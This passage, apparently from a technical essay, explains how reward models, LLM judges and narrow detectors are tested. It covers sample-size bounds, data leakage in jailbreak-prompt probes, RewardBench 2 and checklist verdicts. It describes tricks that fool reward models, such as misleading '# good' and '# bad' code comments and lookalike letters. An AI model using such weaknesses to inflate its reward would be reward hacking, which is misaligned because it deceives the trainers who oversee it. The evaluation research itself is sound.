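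Wording the criteria more carefully may not help much. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being applied explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular reply. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and to split on those in between. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can supply missing context. But a suite made only of clear cases, like HateCheck, leaves out the borderline replies, where a detector is most likely to make mistakes and where nobody can be certain that it has made one.

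### Using one judge to check another

A second judge can replace expensive human labels as a check on the first only if the two make different mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Perplexity's Decider, the language models repeated most of Decider's confident errors. The overlap was even larger with Jev, another model that returns only probabilities. On the 84 graded items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A tester who treated agreement as proof would have marked nearly all of those errors as correct.

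More expensive language models from the same companies repeated almost as many, and combining the judges in a jury never clearly beat the best single judge. The overlap is smaller for yes-or-no questions. On HealthBench criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. Some of the "errors" may be disputed labels, since the human raters split on most of the items behind Jev's result. Even so, a second judge would miss a large share of the first one's mistakes.

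Making judges agree with each other doesn't make them right either. Han and Kim identified the rubric clauses on which their five judges disagreed most and had a language model rewrite them, without using human labels. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on the same 0-to-1 scale, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. For health replies and casual dialogue, the rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

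### Test data that flatter a detector

Even when the gold labels are correct, a detector can score misleadingly well if the test examples resemble the training examples too closely. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) examined probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and tested the probes in two ways.

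In ordinary cross-validation, the tester pools and shuffles all the data, trains the probe on four fifths, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every example has been in the test set. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains the probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset, so the probe is always tested on a source that was not in its training data.

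For probes on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The probes put 0.4% of such pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% on unfamiliar sources, or 22 times as many. Conventional held-out test sets did not reveal this drop, giving an AUC of 0.997, because they came from the same sources as the training data. For the six datasets that had such test sets, accuracy was between 1 and 25 percentage points lower on unseen sources. The other three language models in the main comparison had similar gaps.

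Part of the explanation is that datasets have recognisable styles. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. But a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained on five datasets that mixed both kinds, so the one-sided datasets were only part of the problem.

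The refund desk could easily make the same mistake by taking its clean transcripts from real logs and having a language model write all the breaches. A detector might then learn to recognise the language model's style. Minimal contrast pairs remove that shortcut because both halves of a pair share a source. The company could also hold out all the cases from one product line or one writer for the final test. A holistic reward model also learns from collected data, so it needs the same precaution.

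### How many breaches a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of all breaches. The chance that it catches every one of $n$ independent breaches is $(1-p)^n$. If it does catch them all, the tester can rule out any $p$ that would have made this result less than 5% likely, so the number of breaches needed is

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing that a detector's miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 breaches with no misses. In general, if a detector misses none of $n$ breaches, its miss rate is below approximately $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Supporting the claim suggested earlier, that the identity detector passes fewer than one unverified customer in 200, would therefore take about 600 unverified customers with none passed.

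| Claim, with 95% confidence | Misses allowed | Breaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 1 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 2 | 628 |
| Miss rate below 0.5% | 0 | 598 |
| Miss rate below 1% for each of 20 detectors at once | 0 | 597 per detector, 11,940 in all |

The tester has to choose a row in advance. Starting with 299 breaches and adding more after a miss gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

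The last row is larger because 20 tests give 20 chances for a bad detector to pass by luck. If every detector really missed 1% of breaches, each would have a 5% chance of getting through its own 299 cases without a miss. The chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 20 tests, so that a bad detector would pass its test only 0.25% of the time. This doubles the number of cases each detector needs. The correction works even if the detectors tend to make mistakes together.

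These figures assume that the cases are independent, but cases built from the same template are not. A typical HateCheck test has 140 cases, which is what 20 templates would produce with seven groups each. If all 140 were independent, a perfect result would put the miss rate below 2.1%. If the group made no difference to the verdict, the test would effectively contain only 20 cases, and the bound would be 13.9%. The classifier that did so badly on messages about women shows that the group can matter, so the correct bound is somewhere between these two figures.

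Wrong labels can also make a good detector fail. If 1% of the gold labels are mistaken, even a perfect detector has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without an apparent miss. A test this strict is realistic for identity checks, where the account record shows the correct answer, but not for criteria on which physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases.

The judges described above are far from this standard. Verdicts that match people's 89% of the time would differ from them in about 33 of 300 cases. A detector that reads a log field might pass, and so might a well-tested judge on a very plain question. For most current judges on most published criteria, such a test would be useful for measuring how often they fail.

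### When breaches are rare

Suppose the refund agent discloses private data in one conversation out of 1,000, and that the disclosure detector misses 1% of disclosures and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean conversations. Over 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations with a disclosure | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 conversations without one | 999 | 98,901 |

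Only 9% of the flagged conversations contain a disclosure, although the detector is right 99% of the time both on conversations that contain one and on those that don't. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 2,995 clean conversations with no false alarm, ten times as many as showing that it is below 1%.

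The harm from false alarms depends on how the detector is used. If staff investigate every flag, they will waste most of their time. If the detector is part of a reward, the 999 false alarms lower the scores of good conversations. Random false alarms add some noise to training. But if they all come from one cause, such as order numbers that look like social security numbers, the reward discourages the policy from mentioning order numbers.

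Natural test cases are also hard to find because disclosures are rare. Collecting 300 real disclosures by random sampling would mean reading about 300,000 conversations, and collecting the 597 needed for a joint claim would mean reading almost 600,000. Reading only the flagged conversations is much quicker, but it can't reveal the breaches the detector missed. Testers therefore write breaches themselves, or insert them into real transcripts as Mohammadi did. The bound then applies to real breaches only as far as they resemble the written ones, and Fomin's results are a reason for caution about that.

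### Testing a holistic reward model for the same 20 faults

The same formulas apply to narrow and holistic checkers. Bounding a holistic reward model's miss rate at 1% for each of the same 20 faults also takes 597 cases per fault. Each case is now a pair, a sound transcript and a copy with one fault, and the model misses the fault if it does not score the faulty copy lower.

A weaker claim, about the model's average miss rate, needs far fewer test cases. If the model makes no mistakes on 299 pairs that mix all 20 faults, its average miss rate is below 1%. But if the faults appear equally often, the model could still miss 20% of the cases of one fault. A tester who pooled the cases for 20 detectors in the same way would learn equally little about each detector.

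The holistic model may need more cases, because one quality can offset another in its score. A disclosure might lower the score of a curt reply but not of a warm one, so the tester has to vary everything else that could affect the score. Twenty faults also form 190 pairs to consider. With detectors, the aggregation rule gives the score for any combination without further tests, as long as each verdict stays the same when other faults are present. The halo effect in prompted judges suggests that verdicts will sometimes change, so both designs need some tests of combined faults.

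Detectors have a larger advantage in labelling. A person can label a transcript for one predicate without weighing anything else in it, and the label stays valid if the company later changes the other detectors or their weights. For their rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues tuned the grader with only 518 labelled replies. One transcript can also test several detectors. A conversation in which the agent verifies the customer and then reads out a fraud note is a breach for the disclosure detector and a clean case for the identity detector. A preference between two whole transcripts doesn't record which difference decided it. This advantage shrinks when testers insert the faults themselves, because they know the right answer for both designs.

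A detector's errors are also easier to find and fix. If a holistic model fails the disclosure tests, the tester knows which fault it overlooks, just as CheckList's users knew that a model had trouble with negation. But correcting the error usually means retraining the whole model, which may change how it responds to the 19 other faults, so the tester has to rerun all 12,000 cases. A company that rewords the prompt of its disclosure detector has to rerun only about 600. If one language model answers all 20 questions, however, replacing that model means rerunning all 12,000.

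Tests are worth rerunning after a change, because a change that helps on average can still introduce errors. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch added five worked examples to a judge's prompt for marking chemistry answers, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 verdicts. The new prompt corrected 54 verdicts but got 32 wrong that had been right.

Old cases can catch this kind of damage, but they can't support a claim about the repaired detector's miss rate. Once someone has adjusted a detector until it passes a set of cases, a perfect score on those cases is no longer evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Each repair therefore requires testing on another 300 to 600 breaches that nobody used to make the repair.

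## How holistic reward models are tested and what the scores predict

People test a holistic reward model by checking how it ranks several responses to the same prompt. The simplest test item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The better response is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one mentions three animals (sharks, whales and dolphins) instead of two.

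Suppose a reward model scores the first response 1.3 and the second 0.9. It has ranked them correctly, so it passes the item. It would fail if the scores were reversed. Only the order matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. The model's accuracy is the share of items it passes, and guessing gives 50%.

The research institute Ai2 released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark of this kind, in March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. It measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Within a year the best models scored above 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

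### What RewardBench 2 contains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most items now have one right response and three wrong ones, and a model passes an item only if it ranks the right response first, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ranked 90% of pairs correctly would pass about 73% of these items if its errors were independent, because $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users.

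The table lists the six subsets and the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the original results.

| Subset | Items | What makes a response right | Where the label comes from | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checks the rule | 66.3 |
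| Maths | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should decline | Rubrics and human annotators | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The researchers wrote the items | 81.2 |

The Ties items, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have more than one right answer. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be bigger than the gaps among the right ones, so that training doesn't push a policy towards always saying "red".

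Most of these labels answer narrow questions. Malik and colleagues chose items like these because they consider labels based on people's overall preferences too subjective. For the items with precise instructions, a short program acts as a narrow detector and supplies the correct labels for testing holistic reward models. The best model fails a third of these items.

The overall score is a plain average of the six subsets, so one Ties item counts almost five times as much as one Focus item. Scores on small subsets are also uncertain. For example, a score of 66.3 on 160 items has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Each safety item compares one refusal with three responses that comply, so a model that always favoured refusals would get full marks. OpenAI's first attempt at training on human safety comparisons produced a policy with that fault, which the safety subset would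 not have revealed.

### Current scores

The Skywork model averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and prompted judges now score about as well. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash written advice for each subset on how to compare responses and what to prioritise. A language model had developed the advice from 100 items per subset. On the five subsets other than Ties, the advice raised the judge's average from 68.3 to 86.8, compared with 84.7 for the Skywork model. The 2.1-point difference between the two models could be chance, because setting aside the 100 items per subset left only 60 test items on precise instructions and 83 on maths.

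RM-Bench, the benchmark whose short and long answers showed how poorly Nemotron's correctness score worked, shows more progress. It tests whether a reward model can tell a right answer from a wrong one whatever their style. On its "easy" pairs the right answer is the longer or more elaborately formatted one, on "normal" pairs the styles match, and on "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these results:

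| Pairs | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | ArmoRM | Nemotron-340B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | The same model, trained on 40 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Normal | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Hard | 42.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 | 86.5 | 93.5 |
| Average | 67.6 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 92.8 | 96.0 |

The older 27-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style swayed it more than correctness did. The newest model is less than a third of that size and almost always ranks the right answer higher. Developers could fix most of the fault, once they had a benchmark that exposed it, without splitting the reward into detectors.

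### The same responses in different words

A reward model can also score high by relying on patterns that happen to work on one benchmark. To look for such patterns, Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. These are invariance tests like those in CheckList, applied to pairs of responses.

Nine of the transformations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Another ten imitate noise in real use, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. The other nine target code, maths or safety. One of the code transformations adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, which doesn't change what either program does.

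Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top reward models as of December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of two of them before and after some of the changes. The first model scores each response, and the second is a language model that reads both responses and picks one.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
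| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats exchanged in maths | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading "good" and "bad" comments in code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Wrong program pasted after the right one, and vice versa | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

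The change in the maths items exposed a flaw in RewardBench. Every right answer was in a LaTeX box and every wrong one came after an "# Answer" heading, so a model could do well by recognising the format. Fomin's probes could similarly do well by recognising the source of a prompt.

Of the seven models that score responses, the one most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 transformations. A company that chose its reward model from the leaderboard alone might therefore have chosen the wrong one.

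Wu and colleagues made a reward model more robust to altered inputs by training it to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. On the harder chat items, the new model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the original versions (66.4% against 70.6%) but more accurate on the altered versions (57.7% against 54.1%). It also handled changes other than paraphrase better, although it had never trained on them.

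Wu and colleagues tested only holistic models, so these results don't show that narrow detectors are more robust. Paraphrasing the conversation wouldn't affect code that reads the "identity verified" field, but it might affect a prompted judge that reads the whole transcript. The company could run the same 19 template and noise tests on its judge without new gold labels.

### Choosing a response and training a policy

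The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy. The policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models choose among responses. They took prompts from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. A policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores on the maths subset predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

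The scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models and tested the results on nine tasks, where the policy had averaged 54.1 before training. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60.

Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They came from a different lineage than the policy, meaning that the developer had started from a different language model. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, but a reward model built on Llama Instruct was still a poor match for the Tulu policy. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts were very different from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a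 top reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading that reward model.

### Accurate rewards that barely move the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this gap. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The relevant quantity is reward variance, the spread of the scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

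$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$. Suppose a policy can write only four responses, each equally likely, with true qualities 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two reward models score the responses as follows.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
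| Score of the response with quality 1 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Quality 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Quality 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Quality 4 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.000125 | 0.135 |
| Policy's average quality after one training step | 2.51 | 2.88 |

The policy starts with an average quality of 2.50. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. A training step changes the logit in proportion to

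$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

I chose a step size of 4 for both models, so each logit changes by the response's score minus the average score. The best response's probability rises from 25% to 25.4% with model A and to 38.5% with model B, even though B ranks the two worst responses in the wrong order.

Multiplying all of model A's scores by 20 would solve the problem here. Trainers usually put rewards on a common scale, but they use the same scale for many prompts. Even after rescaling, a reward model can give widely different scores to responses the policy rarely produces and nearly equal scores to those it produces often. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy and badly for another, which may be partly why lineage matters.

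Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large if nothing else changes.

They then tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with a low variance of 0.111 by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. A learned reward model with a variance of 0.630 improved the policy much faster, even though it ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. But in longer runs, policies trained on inaccurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

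Across the reward models in this experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on a standard dataset correlated at −0.51, partly because the reward models included one that the researchers had made accurate but slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts the results of selection so much better than the results of training.

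Accuracy tests of detectors have the same limitation. If every response to a prompt gets the same verdicts, the policy can't learn anything from that prompt, however accurate the verdicts are.

### Errors that help and judges that train badly

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is usually benign. An error can even help if it gives a low score to a mediocre response. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response, training first makes that response almost certain, and the policy then takes a very long time to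 move to the best one. If the 0.8 is changed to −1, the policy goes straight to the best response.

In their April 2026 study, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the gains with the reward models' accuracy. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the gains better, but every correlation was still below 0.4, and some were negative. They again used ArmoRM's scores as the measure of true quality, but saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies and when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

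*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found cases in which more accurate judges usually gave worse training results. The judges were language models that compared pairs of short stories. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and "answer-only" judges just chose. The thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at all five sizes. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating. Their average lead across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

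More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful. One thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

This is weaker evidence against accuracy than it first appears, because the final ratings came from another language model, an answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes. It may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the answer-only side won 42, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained by an answer-only judge began with the same line, and few readers would consider that better writing. The two kinds of judge had also been trained in different ways, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference.

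None of these studies shows that detector accuracy predicts training results better than a holistic reward model's test score does. The studies also don't include a search for outputs that fool a reward model. Such a search might predict training failures better than a fixed test set.

### The case for testing the reward as a whole

A ranking test of a holistic reward model checks the same score that the policy trains on. Tests of the refund desk's three detectors don't check their weighted sum, so all three detectors could pass while the sum still gave the maximum score to an agent that issued the refund before verifying the customer.

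A whole-reward test also doesn't need a complete list of criteria. Experienced staff choosing the better of two ordinary transcripts can mark down an undeserved refund even if nobody wrote a detector for it. Yue and colleagues examined cases in which a judge chose the wrong response while using a rubric that a language model had written from the prompt alone. They attributed 34.2% of these failures to missing criteria and another 24.1% to criteria that were too rigid or didn't fit the responses. Human experts may write rubrics with fewer gaps, but they also have to think of each fault in advance.

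A holistic reward model can also be tested on particular skills. RewardBench 2 reports separate results for factuality, maths and instruction following, and a company could add a subset for each of its own rules.

This is a good reason to test any reward as a whole, including one made from detectors. A weighted sum of detector verdicts also scores each response, so a tester can check whether it ranks pairs correctly. Mu and colleagues did this by counting how often their total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one. A company can build its reward from detectors and still use staff comparisons to look for faults the detectors miss.

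The main difficulty is deciding which response is better overall. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, told VentureBeat that a good response depends heavily on the user's context and goals. One reviewer at the refund desk might choose the agent that followed every step, and another the agent that was quick and kind to an upset customer. A tester could not mark either choice as a mistake. Malik and colleagues avoided most such disputes by choosing items with checkable answers, but this limits what a high score can show, because a model can score correct maths answers above wrong ones and still predict poorly which of two sound replies people would prefer.

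A failed comparison also doesn't show why the reward model failed. If the model scores the list of three sea animals above "Dolphin and shark", it may have missed the word "two", or it may favour longer answers. To find out, a tester has to write more pairs that each test a narrow question by changing one thing, such as two answers of equal length with different numbers of animals.

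## Narrow and holistic verdicts compared on the same responses

Accuracy figures from separate studies can't show whether narrow questions help, because the judges, tasks and labels differ. A fairer test gives one judge the same responses twice, once with a question about the whole response and once with a separate question about each requirement.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, compared the two kinds of verdict at the AI company Cohere. A small language model wrote responses to prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned keyword. Two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, then judged whether each response satisfied the whole prompt (the holistic verdict) and whether it followed a single instruction (the narrow verdict). The program supplied the gold labels for both.

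| Judge | Question | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | Whole response | 52.3% | 33.8% |
| 20 billion parameters | One instruction | 12.7% | 28.3% |
| 120 billion parameters | Whole response | 44.8% | 29.1% |
| 120 billion parameters | One instruction | 14.0% | 28.8% |

Narrow questions mainly reduced false alarms. The smaller judge wrongly rejected more than half of the good responses when it judged them whole, but only about one in eight of the instructions that a response had followed. False passes fell much less, and with the larger judge they hardly changed.

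An auditor usually has more reason to worry about false passes than false alarms. Training can spread a fault that the judge misses, while a false alarm mainly reduces the policy's reward for good work. Even with narrow questions, both judges passed more than a quarter of the broken instructions, over 50 times the limit of one in 200 that an auditor might set for the refund desk's identity detector.

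Narrow verdicts don't always have such a high false-pass rate. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges checked research plans against rubrics. When human experts found that a plan broke a rubric item, the judges passed that item 2% to 11% of the time. But these judges were stricter than the experts overall, which helps explain the low rate.

### Part of the gap comes from the labels

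The holistic false-alarm rates are probably too high. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a prompt asks for two science fiction books with their authors and the closing words "Happy Reading!" A response lists *1984* and *Brave New World* and ends with those words. The program labels it correct because it finds two items and the closing words. A judge that reads the whole response may reject it because people often class both books as political fiction. The comparison counts that rejection as a false alarm, although the judge may have caught a real fault that the program can't check.

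The narrow questions covered exactly what the gold labels measured, while the holistic question was broader. Some of the improvement therefore comes from asking the judge about the same thing the program checked. This still helps anyone who wants to test the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge became better at recognising good responses.

The judges also worked from a perfect checklist, since each item was an instruction that the program could check. In practice, somebody has to write the items. When Dash and colleagues had a language model write them, most checklists had five to eight items. Some left out requirements, and others added irrelevant ones, such as whether the response was engaging.

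### Why averaging verdicts reduces noise

Suppose a checklist has $K$ items and the reward is the share that the judge marks as met. If each verdict has variance $v$, and the errors in any two verdicts have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar J) = \frac{v}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), the average of six verdicts has one sixth of the variance of a single verdict. If the correlation is 0.3, the average has 42% of that variance, and adding more verdicts can't bring it below 30%. Dash and colleagues prove the result for independent errors and note that correlation reduces the gain.

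Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the disclosure detector always misses account numbers written out in words, adding detectors for other faults won't fix that.

Partial credit is another problem, because a response that meets two of three requirements gets about two thirds of the reward even if the user needed all three. To show how this affects the comparison, the table applies the error rates above to a response that meets all three requirements and to a response that breaks one. It assumes that the errors are independent.

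| Judge and scoring rule | Average score, all met | Average score, one broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, holistic verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 20 billion, average of three verdicts | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 20 billion, all three must pass | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 120 billion, holistic verdict | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 120 billion, average of three verdicts | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
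| 120 billion, all three must pass | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Compared with the holistic verdict, averaging widens the gap between good and faulty responses for the smaller judge but narrows it for the larger one. The averaged scores are less noisy for both judges, so the gap alone doesn't show which reward is better. Still, Dash and colleagues' training results fit the same pattern. The checklist beat the holistic verdict by 3.4 points with the smaller judge and lost by 0.6 with the larger one.

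If all three verdicts must be "yes", the faulty response passes only about 22% of the time. Correlated errors could raise this, but never above the 28% false-pass rate of the verdict on the broken requirement, because a "no" from that verdict is enough to block the response. The table is only a rough guide, since the holistic rates also cover responses that broke more than one instruction. But it shows that an auditor can't use the detectors' error rates alone to tell how many faulty responses will pass. A strict rule also has a drawback in training, because it gives the policy no credit for fixing one fault while another remains.

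Dash and colleagues also work out when an averaged score is less biased than a holistic verdict, compared with a perfect all-or-nothing reward. A faulty response satisfies their condition if

$$\alpha'\,\Delta \;\le\; q'-q$$

Here $\Delta$ is the share of requirements that the response meets, $\alpha'$ is 1 minus the two narrow error rates, and $q'-q$ is the reduction in the false-pass rate. For the smaller judge, $\alpha'$ is 0.590 and the reduction is 0.055, so the condition fails once a faulty response meets more than about 9% of its requirements. For the larger judge, it fails above 0.5%.

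By their count, 81.5% of the responses satisfied either the condition for a faulty response or the easier condition for a correct one. With limits this low, nearly all the other 18.5% must have met some requirements and broken others. Averaging makes the bias worse for these partly correct responses, and a longer checklist can't remove it. They include the conversation in which a refund agent does everything right except keep a customer's data private.

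### How much one verdict reveals about one criterion

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give a different argument for narrow questions. Suppose a judge compares two stories for originality, and $\Delta_m$ is the true difference in originality. The judge picks the more original story with a probability that depends on $\Delta_m$ alone. A holistic judge's choice instead depends on

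$$\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the weight that the judge gives to originality and $Z_m$ is the weighted difference in everything else. A more original story can lose because it has a weaker plot, and the verdict doesn't reveal that this was the reason.

Motwani and colleagues measure the loss with Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity from data. When the stories are close, a holistic verdict carries about $\alpha_m^2$ times as much information about originality as a verdict on originality alone. Their rubric for fiction has 13 criteria. If all 13 had equal weight, the ratio would be $1/13^2$, so it would take about 169 holistic comparisons to learn as much about originality as from one narrow comparison. They call the analysis informal, and it assumes that a judge is as sensitive to a difference in originality as to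 an equal difference in overall quality.

This is a strong argument for using narrow verdicts to find what is wrong with an output, but it doesn't show that they measure overall quality better. Under the same assumptions, averaging 13 narrow comparisons, one per criterion, gives exactly as much information about overall quality as 13 independent holistic comparisons. Each narrow comparison covers only a thirteenth of the total, but averaging cancels much of the noise.

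A judge that compares the same two stories 13 times does not give 13 independent verdicts, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. Asking different questions may lead to more varied mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both repetition and different questions on coding agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful attempt with a failed one, and its accuracy was the share of pairs in which it scored the successful attempt higher.

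With one evaluation per pair, the judge was right 74.7% of the time. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations raised this to 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the early repeats. In a separate experiment, the judge scored three criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4% accuracy, and all three together gave 78.3%.

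The combined criteria therefore did slightly better than 16 repetitions, but this is weak evidence for splitting the question into criteria. The experiment on criteria had no holistic prompt as a baseline. Combining three criteria takes three times as many evaluations as using one, so some of the gain may come from repetition. The judge also rated each criterion on a 20-point scale rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts.

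A holistic judge can also improve without a checklist. Kwok and colleagues gained 4.4 points by using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of taking the most likely score. For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, an ordinary 5-point judge gave both the same score in 88 out of 100 runs and scored the correct attempt higher in the other 12. The finer method never tied, but it scored the wrong attempt higher in 23 runs.

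### Adding criteria to a holistic judgement

A judge can also consider separate criteria and then make an overall decision. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) tests this by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers that people had also compared. On the 0-to-1 scale of agreement, the plain comparison scored 0.61 for summaries and 0.49 for other writing.

For summaries, giving the judge a list of criteria before it chose raised agreement to 0.68. For written content, the judge marked both answers on every criterion and then gave an overall verdict in the same call, which raised agreement to 0.79. Neither method used a fixed formula to turn marks into a choice. The results favour explicit criteria but don't show that a weighted sum of narrow verdicts would predict people's preferences equally well.

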